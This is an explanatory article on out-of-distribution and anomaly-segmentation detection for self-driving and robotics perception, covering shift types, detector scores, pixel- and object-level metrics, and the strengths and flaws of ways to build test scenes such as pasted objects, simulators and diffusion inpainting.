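# Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks for driving and robotics, and the limits of simple obstacle changes

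## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is it scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying, while a machine-learning system runs, inputs that come from conditions different from those in its training data. An OOD detector gives each input, or each pixel of an image, an unfamiliarity score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers want these alarms in self-driving cars and robots because a learned component still produces an output when the input is unfamiliar, and that output can look as sound as any other.

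The usual example is lost cargo, such as a pallet that has slid off a truck and lies in the lane ahead. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first public dataset of such hazards, with pallets, balls and other objects lying in real streets. The paper cites 25,000 crashes a year from road debris in the United States (a count reported in 2004) and roughly 150 deaths in 2011 from accidents with lost hazardous cargo.

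Many driving systems pass the camera image of that pallet through a semantic segmentation network, a neural network that assigns every pixel to one class from a fixed list, such as road, sidewalk, car or person. Researchers usually train these networks on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from European cities whose evaluation uses 19 classes, and pallets are not among them. The network has no "none of these" option, so it must give the pallet's pixels one of the labels it has. If that label is road, the planning software has no obstacle to brake for. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows a dog on the road that a segmentation network labels as road. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger that a leading network of the time labelled as a person with high confidence, an error that would still make a car brake.

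Anomaly segmentation, the pixel-level form of OOD detection, marks which pixels of an image belong to objects outside the known classes.

### The kinds of shift

In supervised learning, training data consists of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is the correct answer. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of these pairs in training and in testing or use, $P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x,y)$. Since $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, the shift can affect the distribution of inputs $p(x)$, the relationship between inputs and answers $p(y \mid x)$, or both.

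Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then runs at night. The model should still label a pedestrian in the dark as a pedestrian. A blurred camera or heavier fog than the designers expected causes the same kind of shift. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes household robot arms that learn to handle objects in a laboratory and then go to homes where the clothes, pots and pans look different. The robot should still pick up an unfamiliar pan by its handle.

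Semantic shift means that the test data contains kinds of object that were not among the training classes. The dog on the road is an example from driving. Sinha and colleagues give an example from robotics, in which a delivery drone's perception network encounters types of object that were not in its training data. None of the model's labels is correct for such an object, so according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the model should not make a prediction.

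Under concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the right answer is different even though the inputs may look exactly as before. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that steers with a learned model of its own motion. As the actuators wear out, the same command in the same state produces a different movement, and the model's predictions become dangerously wrong. Hodge and colleagues use a change in tyre grip as an example of changed dynamics. With less grip, the same brake pressure at the same speed gives a longer stopping distance. Most of the detectors described below examine only $x$, so they can't detect a change in grip if the road looks the same.

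There is also label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians.

Papers define these terms differently. Hodge and colleagues classify concept shift as a type of semantic shift, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines semantic shift as a changed relation between input and target, which most others would call concept shift. A single real-world change can also involve more than one kind of shift. Hodge and colleagues list importing a car built for American roads to Britain as a cause of covariate shift, since the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. But the same view of an empty two-way street now requires driving on the other side, which is concept shift on the strict definition. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection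 and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats covariate and semantic shift as two independent axes, which seems more useful because an input can be unfamiliar along both, as with a dog on the road at night.

Papers also use the word "anomaly" in nearly opposite senses. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses it only for objects that fit none of the class definitions in the training data, and explicitly excludes a car in a novel colour. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) uses it for rare instances within a known distribution, such as an odd type of vehicle, and reserves "OOD object" for unknown categories.

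### Unfamiliar to which system?

Whether an image is out of distribution depends on the model's training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* uses the bicycle as its example of an unknown concept that a detector should flag, but bicycles are an ordinary class in Cityscapes. The original Lost and Found data included bicycles and children as hazards. Blum and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both removed those images before testing networks trained on Cityscapes, because the objects were not new to those networks.

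Whether an input is out of distribution depends on the model as well as the data. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with nested regions, using traffic signs as the example. The largest region is everything that could happen in the world. The next is the operational design domain, the conditions in which the engineers specify that the system must work safely. The innermost is the part of that domain that the trained model covers. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the design domain of a car for the European market. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the design domain, but the model may never have learned it. A sign with adequate training images can still fall into a gap in the model if the settings that gave the best overall training score work poorly for that sign. To the safety engineer, all three are failures to recognise a sign, although the designers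 had ruled out only the Chinese one.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose detecting the inputs that a model gets wrong, whatever their relation to the training data. They call these inputs "out of model scope", and they only partly overlap with OOD inputs. A network may correctly label a car in fog that was absent from its training data, and it may mislabel a car on a clear day. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a trained classifier usually gets even some of its own training examples wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors. Guérin and colleagues also found that ranking monitors by how well they spot unfamiliar inputs does not reliably identify the one that best catches mistakes.

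Sinha and colleagues draw a related distinction, which is probably the most helpful one for reading benchmark results. They observe that OOD has no agreed definition and offer two views of the problem. One concerns whether the population of inputs has shifted, so that $P_{\text{test}}$ differs from $P_{\text{train}}$, and how the shift affects the model's average loss. The other, which they call functional uncertainty, concerns whether a particular input is within the region where a given model $f$ is competent. Even when $P_{\text{test}} = P_{\text{train}}$, a model can still fail on a rare input, because a finite training set contains few examples like it. A population shift can also leave most single predictions intact.

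The population view is hard to apply to a single drive. Engineers train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips in all kinds of weather, but one trip usually has only one kind. Sinha and colleagues note that the inputs during that trip therefore differ in distribution from the training data, even if every image resembles something in it. A detector that compared the last ten minutes with the whole training set could correctly report a shift on an ordinary rainy afternoon.

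Functional uncertainty also depends on what the model is for, since judging whether it is competent requires a measure of performance. The measure can be generic, such as how far the model's class probabilities are from the true ones, or specific to the task, such as how well the drone lands.

### Noticing a change and coping with it

Detection means noticing that conditions have changed, while generalisation means acting well despite the change. Largely separate research communities study the two. The survey *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) leaves generalisation out of its scope. It explains the division by the kind of shift: generalisation techniques mainly address covariate shift, where the classes stay the same and the model should keep working, while detection mainly addresses new classes, where the model should stop and report the problem.

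Sinha and colleagues distinguish domain generalisation from domain adaptation. In domain generalisation, the model is trained only on the original data and must cope with an unknown test distribution. In domain adaptation, engineers have some inputs from the new conditions and use them to adjust the model. For example, a company that takes its delivery drones to a new country can use domain adaptation if it can run a few trial flights there. Simple adaptation methods often bring large gains in such cases.

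A driving system needs to detect both kinds of shift and to drive well under both. Suppose a car trained in daytime drives at night for the first time. Its detector may raise an alarm on every frame while the car drives well, in which case the detector has noticed a real change but the alarms are useless. Or the detector may stay silent while the car drifts across the lane markings. A benchmark needs to record both alarms and driving performance to show whether the shift was dangerous and whether the detector gave a warning. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* uses night driving to argue that detectors of covariate shift are necessary too, because performance could be expected to degrade at night even when every object is of a familiar kind.

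### How a detector scores an input

The oldest score takes the network's confidence straight from its output. For each pixel the network computes one raw number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The detector takes the largest of these probabilities and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. Zhao, Li and Guo (2025) explain in *From Pixel to Mask* that this can fail in both directions. A familiar pixel can get a low maximum because several similar known classes split the probability, while an object unlike any known class can still get a high one. Jung and colleagues point out that the exponential function worsens the problem by turning a modest lead in the logits into near certainty.

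The energy score keeps information that softmax throws away. It combines the logits of all classes, with a scaling constant $T$:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{c} e^{z_c / T}$$

Higher energy counts as less familiar. Suppose one pixel has the logits 12, 4 and 3, and another has 5, −3 and −4. The gaps between the classes are identical, so softmax gives the top class 99.95% in both cases. With $T = 1$ the energies are about −12 and −5, so a threshold on energy can separate the pixels. The max logit is a simpler score that uses only the largest $z_c$. Jung and colleagues found that each class has its own typical range of logits, so pixels of an unknown object that the network labels as road can have higher max logits than pixels of a real train. They correct for this by subtracting the mean for the predicted class and dividing by the standard deviation, $(z_{\max} - \mu_c)/\sigma_c$, both computed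 from the training images. The energy score should have the same problem, because it nearly equals the negative max logit whenever one class dominates.

Distance methods look inside the network. An intermediate layer turns each input into a vector of features $h$, and inputs of the same class tend to cluster there. The Mahalanobis method fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ to the training features of each class, and scores a new input by its distance from the nearest one:

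$$d(h) = \min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}$$

Zhao and colleagues note that computing these statistics requires access to the training data, which a carmaker that buys its perception software may not have. Unfamiliar asphalt is also far from the training data, and Chan and colleagues report that methods based on the statistics of Cityscapes degrade when the road surface changes.

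Density models come closest to the literal meaning of "out of distribution". They estimate an input's probability $p(x)$ under the training distribution and use $-\log p(x)$ as the score. Estimating the probability of a whole image is hard, so researchers often estimate the density of its features instead, as Blum and colleagues did with the intermediate layers of a segmentation network. They found useful information in those layers, but changes in visual appearance could mislead the score.

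Reconstruction methods redraw the scene and look for differences from the original. In one common version, a generative model paints a street image using only the label map from the segmentation network. If the network labelled the dog as road, the painted image shows road where the dog stood, and comparing the two images reveals the dog. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) describes a variant that repaints the road area and passes the original and repainted images to a second network, which looks for discrepancies. This variant uses ordinary segmentation to locate the road. It includes all pixels labelled road or sidewalk, plus any patch of another class that road fully encloses, since the segmentation network may give part of an obstacle some other label. Jung and colleagues consider the time needed for repainting a drawback of these methods in a moving car.

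Outlier exposure is a training method that can be combined with most of these scores. In the usual version, as Shoeb and colleagues describe it, researchers cut objects from a general image collection such as COCO, paste them into street scenes and fine-tune the network to give low confidence on the pasted objects while still segmenting the familiar classes correctly. The training loss becomes $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{outlier}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. Some versions reward an even spread of probability over the classes, others push the logits down, and others add an explicit "unknown" class. Researchers hope that a network trained on pasted sheep and sofas will also give low confidence on a pallet. Shoeb and colleagues stress the risk that it learns to recognise the particular objects used in training instead. They also remark that different methods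 use different objects and that little research has looked at how the choice affects the result.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to most of this programme. They argue that neither a classifier's uncertainty nor distance in its feature space is the same as unfamiliarity. For example, a vehicle halfway between a car and a van is hard to classify but familiar, and a pallet could land close to the road in feature space if the network never needed the features that would separate them. Li and colleagues conclude that such errors are irreducible, that larger models, more data and outlier exposure do not remove the mismatch, and that density models also have fundamental limits. The objection is sound as a matter of definition, but it does not establish how often the mismatch matters. A score with the wrong meaning may still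 rank most pallets above most asphalt, and the benchmarks measure that ranking.

### Scoring by pixel

To score a detector, one needs test images in which people have marked the true obstacle pixels. Call that set $\mathcal{Y}_1$ and the familiar pixels $\mathcal{Y}_0$. For a threshold $\delta$, let $\hat{\mathcal{Y}}(\delta)$ be the pixels whose unfamiliarity score exceeds it. Then

$$\text{precision}(\delta) = \frac{|\mathcal{Y}_1 \cap \hat{\mathcal{Y}}(\delta)|}{|\hat{\mathcal{Y}}(\delta)|}, \qquad \text{recall}(\delta) = \frac{|\mathcal{Y}_1 \cap \hat{\mathcal{Y}}(\delta)|}{|\mathcal{Y}_1|}$$

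Precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are obstacle, and recall is the share of obstacle pixels that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, sums up the whole trade-off in one number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{AUPRC} = \int_0^1 \text{precision} \; d(\text{recall})$$

FPR95 looks at a single point on that trade-off. It is the share of familiar pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones:

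$$\text{FPR}_{95} = \min_{\delta} \left\{ \frac{|\hat{\mathcal{Y}}(\delta) \cap \mathcal{Y}_0|}{|\mathcal{Y}_0|} \;:\; \text{recall}(\delta) \geq 0.95 \right\}$$

In an invented example, an image has 2,000,000 pixels, of which 1,000 belong to an obstacle. A detector has an FPR95 of 1%, which seems very good.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle pixels | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
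| Familiar pixels | 19,990 | 1,979,010 | 1,999,000 |
| Total | 20,940 | 1,979,060 | 2,000,000 |

Precision is 950 / 20,940, or about 4.5%. The detector flags about 21 pixels of harmless street for every obstacle pixel it correctly flags. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, it could flag at most 950 harmless pixels, a false positive rate of just under 0.05%.

The proportions in the invented example are close to those of real test sets. Lost and Found images have a little over two million pixels (2048 by 1024). Chan and colleagues calculate that the average obstacle covers about 0.1% of the image in their own road-obstacle set and slightly less in a filtered version of Lost and Found, compared with 0.05% for the invented obstacle.

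Because of this imbalance, Blum and colleagues don't use the more familiar ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. The detector in the example reaches 95% recall at a 1% false positive rate, so the area under its ROC curve is at least 0.94, whatever its results at other thresholds. That area doesn't show that most of the pixels it flags are false positives. AUPRC does better because precision compares false positives with true positives and ignores the many pixels that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. A detector that scored pixels at random would get 0.5 for the area under the ROC curve and about 0.0005 for AUPRC.

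A detector can score well on AUPRC and badly on FPR95. Shoeb and colleagues list one with an AUPRC of 83.7% and an FPR95 of 100% on the same test set. This can happen if slightly more than 5% of the obstacle pixels get the lowest possible score. The detector can then reach 95% recall only by flagging every pixel, even though it may rank the other pixels very well.

Precision also depends on which pixels the benchmark scores. Suppose it ignores everything off the road, as the obstacle test by Chan and colleagues does, and the road covers 800,000 of the two million pixels. At the same 1% false positive rate, the same detector produces 7,990 false positive pixels, and its precision rises from 4.5% to 10.6%. Scores from full-scene and road-only tests are therefore not comparable, even with the same metric and a similar obstacle.

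FPR95 is computed at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the true obstacle pixels, which can only be found using the test labels. A car on the road has no such labels and must use a threshold fixed beforehand. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing safety requirements in the same form, as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, which is better than asking for "a robust OOD detector". But a threshold that meets the requirement on the test images may fail to meet it under a new kind of shift.

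### Scoring by object

Pixel recall is a poor measure of how well a detector helps a driver avoid obstacles, because large obstacles count for more than small ones. Suppose the 1,000 obstacle pixels in the example are a nearby pallet of 950 and a distant brick of 50. If the detector flags the whole pallet and none of the brick, pixel recall is still 95%, even though it missed half of the obstacles. Shoeb and colleagues, like many others, make this worse by pooling the pixels of all test images before they compute the score, so a few large objects can outweigh dozens of small ones.

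Chan and colleagues therefore add scores that count connected regions, which they call components. Two pixels belong to the same component if they touch, diagonals included, and carry the same label. For each true obstacle $k$, let $P_k$ be all the predicted regions that overlap it, taken together, and let $A_k$ be the pixels of all other true obstacles. The score for that obstacle is an adjusted intersection over union:

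$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|P_k \cap k|}{|k \cup (P_k \setminus A_k)|}$$

Without $A_k$, this is the usual measure of overlap, the shared area divided by the combined area. Removing the pixels in $A_k$ avoids penalising a single predicted region for covering two neighbouring boxes without separating them. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a prediction that covers two such targets scores 0.50 with ordinary overlap and 0.99 with the adjusted version. They reason that a car must detect every hazardous area but has little need to distinguish one box from two within it.

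An obstacle counts as found (a true positive, TP) if its sIoU exceeds a cut-off $\tau$, and as missed (a false negative, FN) otherwise. Each predicted region $\hat{k}$ gets a precision of its own, the positive predictive value or PPV, which is the share of its pixels that lie on any true obstacle. If that share is $\tau$ or less, the region is a false positive (FP). The counts combine into

$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}}$$

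and the benchmark averages this over eleven cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.75.

In the example of the pallet and the brick, the detector finds one obstacle exactly, misses the other, and marks 19,990 false pixels. If those pixels form a single patch of pavement away from the pallet, there is one false region, and $F_1 = 2/(2+1+1) = 0.5$. If they form some 400 specks of about 50 pixels each, $F_1$ falls to roughly 0.005. The pixel scores are the same in both cases, but a planner could perhaps steer around the single patch, while 400 false obstacles would leave it no clear path.

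Object-level scoring requires further choices, because a detector outputs a score for each pixel and the evaluator has to turn those scores into regions. The default procedure of Chan and colleagues uses the threshold that gives the best pixel-level $F_1$, which again requires the test labels. On the road-obstacle images, it also deletes predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels, a limit they took from the smallest labelled obstacles. This removes many small false detections, but it would also delete a correct detection of the brick if the detector flagged only 49 of its 50 pixels.

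## How are out-of-distribution test scenes made?

Pallets and stray animals rarely appear in ordinary street recordings, so researchers make most test scenes or search large archives for them. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) sorts sixteen public datasets by where their unfamiliar objects come from. The source matters because most construction methods leave traces in the images, and a detector can score well by responding to those traces.

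### Hiding a class or degrading the image

The easiest method is to hide a class that a dataset already contains, by moving every image that shows it from the training and validation sets into a new test set. A network trained on the remaining images never learns the class, and the original annotators have already outlined its members in the test images. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation*, did this with motorcycles and trains in BDD100K, a collection of American driving images. They split its 8,000 labelled images into 6,688 for training, 951 for validation and 361 for testing, and called the result BDD-Anomaly. A later edition also hides bicycles.

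The camera, the country and the mix of weather stay the same, and the hidden objects appear where they really stood. But motorcycles are not rare on real roads, and a train looks enough like a bus that a network could confuse them. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, the Vistas-NP dataset avoids such lookalikes by hiding every class of human instead. Moving whole images out of the training data also removes the objects' surroundings. If rails and overhead wires disappear with the trains, a detector may respond to the rails. The hidden class may not be entirely new to the network either, since Hendrycks and colleagues started from one pre-trained on ImageNet, a general photo collection. Chan and colleagues also found labelling mistakes in BDD-Anomaly.

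Image corruption leaves the objects alone and degrades the picture. A program takes a labelled image, applies a filter such as blur or reduced contrast at a chosen strength, and keeps the old label. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, uses ImageNet-C, a test set with fifteen corruptions at graded severities. For each corruption $c$, the score compares the model's error rate $E$, summed over the severities $s$, with that of AlexNet, an older network:

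$$\text{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_s E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The overall score is the average of the fifteen values, and a score above 100 is worse than AlexNet's. Corrupting images produces only covariate shift, because no new kind of object appears. It gives exact control, since the clean and degraded images differ only in the filter. But the filter is also an accidental cue, because a program adds the same kind of blur to every image and a detector may learn to recognise that blur without becoming sensitive to a dirty lens.

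### Pasting cut-out objects

Fishyscapes, the benchmark by Blum and colleagues, includes two datasets of pasted objects. One of them, Fishyscapes Static, pastes objects into the Cityscapes validation images. The objects come from Pascal VOC, a general photo collection whose annotators had already outlined them. Blum and colleagues kept the twelve classes that do not occur in Cityscapes: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and television. They dropped objects that were cut off by the edge of the photo or too small to see.

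Their program then gives each object a random size and position anywhere except on the recording car. It places mammals more often in the lower half of the image, and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. Blum and colleagues set no other limits on placement because they wanted every pixel to be about equally likely to be unfamiliar. Otherwise a detector could score better by favouring the middle of the road. As a result, some scenes are unrealistic, such as one with a sofa halfway up a building. The program also adjusts the object to match the look of Cityscapes images, but it leaves out the steps for shadows and lighting, which would require a 3D model of the object.

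Some of the images also get synthetic fog. Cityscapes is public, so a method could cheat by storing the original images and subtracting them from the test images to find the pasted object. Fog changes the background too, so the object is no longer the only difference. Blum and colleagues write that they add the fog to the familiar pixels. If the pasted object really stays clear, a method could instead detect it by its lack of fog.

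Labeling the images takes almost no extra work, because the outline from Pascal VOC marks the unfamiliar pixels and the Cityscapes annotations mark the familiar ones. The benchmark doesn't score pixels that the Cityscapes annotators had not assigned to a class, because these may be borderline cases. Static has 30 public images and 1,000 hidden ones. Pasted objects cover about 2.4% of the scored pixels, roughly eight times the share that unfamiliar objects cover in the Lost and Found images that Fishyscapes also uses.

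Fishyscapes Web repeats the procedure with new objects every three months. A script searches the internet by keyword for recently uploaded pictures with transparent backgrounds, which already provide the objects' outlines. A person only removes unsuitable pictures, such as those with decorative borders. Participants submit working programs, so Blum and colleagues can run them on pictures uploaded after the programs were written.

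The blending also improved between editions. In March 2019 the program softened the object's edges, moved its brightness towards that of the pixels it covered and added colour noise. For the June edition Blum and colleagues changed the colour matching and added motion blur, blur that depends on the object's position in the image, and a glow that imitates overexposure. The scores before and after show how much such details can matter:

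| Detector | AUPRC, March 2019 | AUPRC, June 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| Extra "void" class | 52.9% | 56.8% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours in feature space | 50.4% | 36.5% |
| Feature density, several layers | 78.9% | 41.9% |

The objects changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blending. But if the June objects had been harder to detect, the first two detectors should also have done worse. It seems more likely that the two feature-based detectors had partly been responding to the cruder blending in March.

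### Placing 3D models in a simulator

Hendrycks and colleagues objected to all pasting because a cut-out keeps the lighting and camera angle of its original photo, so it stands out from the street around it. They added that existing techniques for detecting manipulated photos are good at finding such patches. *Latency-aware Road Anomaly Segmentation in Videos* (2024) makes the same objection.

The blending steps in Fishyscapes address part of this objection by reducing differences in brightness, colour and sharpness, but they can't turn a dog to face the right way or give it a shadow. As a control, Fishyscapes also pastes in objects from known classes, as Bogdoll and colleagues describe. A pasted car counts as familiar, so a detector that flags everything pasted produces false positives. The real photographs from Lost and Found provide a further check because they contain no pasted pixels.

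Hendrycks and colleagues built the whole scene in 3D. Their dataset, StreetHazards, uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine. They spent several months customising both so that they could insert foreign objects, such as a sheep. The simulator renders the street again with the object in it, so the object and the road share the same lighting and camera. The scenes also vary in time of day, cloud and rain.

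The training data consists of 5,125 images from three of CARLA's towns, with labels for twelve classes. The 1,031 validation images come from a fourth town and contain no foreign objects. The 1,500 test images come from two other towns and contain 250 different 3D models from two outside libraries. The simulator records which object produced each pixel, so nobody has to draw outlines.

Hendrycks and colleagues got an AUPRC of 6.6% and an FPR95 of 33.7% on StreetHazards using the maximum softmax probability as the score. Many false positives were at the edges of familiar objects. Class probabilities shift gradually from one label to the next across a boundary, so confidence is low there even when no unfamiliar object is present.

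These results do not show that rendered objects are much harder to detect than pasted ones. StreetHazards and Fishyscapes Static differ in their streets, objects and tested networks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of rendering. A direct test would need the same object, such as a sheep, both pasted and rendered in the same street.

A scene can be lit correctly and still not make sense. Bogdoll and colleagues observe that most of the StreetHazards objects are in places that don't matter for driving, and that many have an implausible location or size. The test towns are also new to the network, so a false positive on an unfamiliar house front may be unrelated to the inserted objects. The object models could provide a subtler cue, because they come from outside libraries and their surfaces may have more or less detail than CARLA's own cars and walls.

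Later simulated datasets put the objects on the road ahead. *Latency-aware Road Anomaly Segmentation in Videos* presents a dataset of 120,000 frames from seven towns, with 21 types of object in front of the car. Another dataset, CARLA-WildLife, has no other vehicles or people in its scenes, so a detector could do well on it by flagging anything that stands on the road. All simulated images also still differ from real ones, and Bogdoll and colleagues warn that good scores on synthetic data do not automatically carry over to real images.

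### Training and testing on pasted objects

Blum and colleagues describe a circularity that can affect any public benchmark of this type. If the familiar images A and the unfamiliar images B are both available for training, one developer might build a detector that can tell A from anything else, while another trains an ordinary classifier to tell A from B. Both get high scores on the benchmark, but the classifier may be useless on images outside both sets.

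Outlier exposure with pasted objects comes close to this case. If the training images have COCO objects and the test images have Pascal VOC objects, both pasted into Cityscapes streets, the backgrounds match and the pasting leaves similar traces. The object classes also overlap, since COCO contains all twelve classes in Fishyscapes Static. The network may have memorised classes such as sheep, and it may also have learned to recognise pasted edges, which a pallet on a real road does not have.

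Hiding the test labels, as Fishyscapes does, doesn't remove this problem, because an engineer can imitate the pasting procedure without seeing the test set. Adding new objects every three months helps against detectors that have memorised particular objects, but not against those that have learned to recognise pasted edges. The pasted known objects penalise detectors that rely on these edges, provided there are enough of these objects to lower the score. The most direct check is to test the same detector on real photographs.

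### Generating objects with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. It can also fill in a masked part of an existing photo, which is called inpainting. Because the model uses the rest of the photo as input, an inpainted object can match the light of the street better than a pasted cut-out does.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, use inpainting to produce training data. They used ChatGPT to list objects that would be unusual in a street. For each edit, their program selects either an existing object, such as a car, or a free patch of road. It cuts out a somewhat larger area, uses Stable Diffusion to draw an object from the list there, and puts the result back into the photo, leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

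The model does not always follow the prompt. When prompted to replace a car with a penguin, it may draw another car or leave a patch of empty road. Ilyas and colleagues therefore run a second model, Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a text. If it finds a car where the penguin should be, the program restores the original image, and if it finds nothing, the program discards the label. They found that the quality of these labels affected the trained detector more than the number or kind of objects did. However, the check keeps an object only if an existing model can recognise it, so it is probably most likely to remove the strangest results.

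Inpainting can also put a horse in the sky or make it as large as a house. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *ClimaOoD*, a dataset of generated street scenes. Their method starts with a BDD100K label map, which records where the road, buildings and cars are. A diffusion model then generates a new street that follows the map, in one of six weather or light conditions. Because the street and the object both come from diffusion models, the object's texture should stand out less, but no part of the image is a real photograph.

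To place the object, the program finds the drivable area in the label map and samples 64 candidate boxes. It adjusts their size for perspective and trains a network on them to predict suitable boxes. A diffusion model then draws an object in each predicted box, and another model, Grounding-SAM, outlines the object to produce the label.

The perspective rule is fairly crude. On a flat road, an object of height $S$ that touches the ground at image row $y$ should appear

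$$h = \frac{S\,(y - y_0)}{C}$$

rows tall, where $y_0$ is the row of the horizon and $C$ is the height of the camera. With a camera at 1.5 metres, 200 rows below the horizon, a dog 0.6 metres tall should take up 80 rows and a horse of 1.6 metres about 213. Liu and colleagues use $h = H/y$, where $H$ is the height of the image. This makes nearer boxes larger only if $y$ counts upwards from the bottom, and it gives the dog and the horse the same box. Still, it seems to be better than no rule. When they removed it, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images (the Fréchet Inception distance) rose from 175.2 to 190.2.

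The full dataset has 10,230 images with 93 kinds of object. Liu and colleagues trained four existing detectors twice, once with their original outlier data and once with ClimaOoD, and tested them on four sets of real photographs. AUPRC was higher with ClimaOoD in 14 of the 16 comparisons.

| Real test set | Mean change in AUPRC (percentage points) | Range over the four detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
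| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | +4.7 | +3.1 to +5.6 |
| RoadAnomaly | +3.8 | +1.9 to +7.3 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | +1.4 | −0.5 to +2.6 |
| RoadObstacle21 | +1.8 | −0.5 to +4.3 |

The mean over all sixteen is about 2.9 points, slightly below the paper's figure of 3.25. FPR95 also improved in 14 of 16 cases. Liu and colleagues give one figure per training run, so the half-point changes may be noise, but a five-point gain on real photographs probably is not.

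It is less clear that physical consistency caused the gain. Liu and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size on two of the detectors. On RoadAnomaly21, clear-weather city scenes from ClimaOoD raised one detector's AUPRC from 89.4% to 90.2%, and the full mix of weather and places raised it to 91.3%. The other detector went from 88.5% to 89.8% and then to 91.1%. So at least half of each detector's improvement came from the variety of weather and places. The rest could be due to better placement, but also to the larger range of objects or better blending.

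Liu and colleagues list two of the four detectors, RbA and RPL, among the methods that train on pasted objects. Before any training on ClimaOoD, these two already reached 78.3% and 70.6% on the real Lost and Found images, which have no pasted edges, so they had learned something more general than how to spot a cut-out. Still, we can't tell from a high score on a pasted test how much of it depends on detecting pasted edges.

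ClimaOoD also comes with a test set of 1,200 images, which Liu and colleagues picked by hand from the 10,230 training images. A detector trained on the full training set has therefore been trained on the test images, so test scores are meaningful only for detectors trained on other data.

### Staging objects and searching driving logs

Researchers can avoid synthetic pixels and capture real light and shadows by putting real objects on a real road, as Pinggera and colleagues did for Lost and Found. They choose objects outside the known classes, place them at various distances, film them from a car or on foot, and outline them by hand. Chan and colleagues had at least three people review each labelled image, which partly explains why such datasets are small.

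Researchers can't record objects in ways that would endanger traffic, as Bogdoll and colleagues point out. The roads therefore tend to be quiet, and the object often lies alone in the middle of the lane. A detector could use that position as a cue, or respond to anything that interrupts the asphalt. Many frames also come from the same few recordings. The Street Obstacle Sequences dataset, for example, has 1,129 labelled frames from 20 videos. Photos of odd street scenes from the web are more varied, but their viewpoints often differ from that of a car's camera.

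The remaining method is to search existing driving logs for strange objects. CODA is a family of such datasets from 2022. Bogdoll and colleagues describe how one large log was searched, starting with data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A program groups the laser points into clusters, finds each cluster in the camera image, runs an object detector on it and discards the clusters that the detector can classify. People then remove false finds from the rest, correct the boxes and add objects that the program missed. This produced 1,057 images, with boxes around the objects but no pixel outlines.

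These scenes really happened, in real traffic, but most of the objects are at the side of the road and have little to do with the car's path. The search also yields mostly unfamiliar objects that a detector scored with low confidence. The classification step would have removed the tiger that a network confidently labelled as a person, and only an attentive annotator could have restored it. A test set like this may overstate the performance of OOD detectors that rely on low confidence, because a similar signal helped to select the images.

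The table compares the construction methods. The entries for cost and control are rough judgements.

| Method | Realism | Control over the change | Cost | Typical flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding a known class | High | Low | Very low | Objects are common or resemble known classes |
| Corrupting images | Medium | Very high | Very low | The filter leaves a recognisable pattern |
| Pasting cut-outs | Low | High | Low | Edges, light and angle give the object away |
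| 3D models in a simulator | Medium | Very high | High at first, then low | The whole scene differs from real images |
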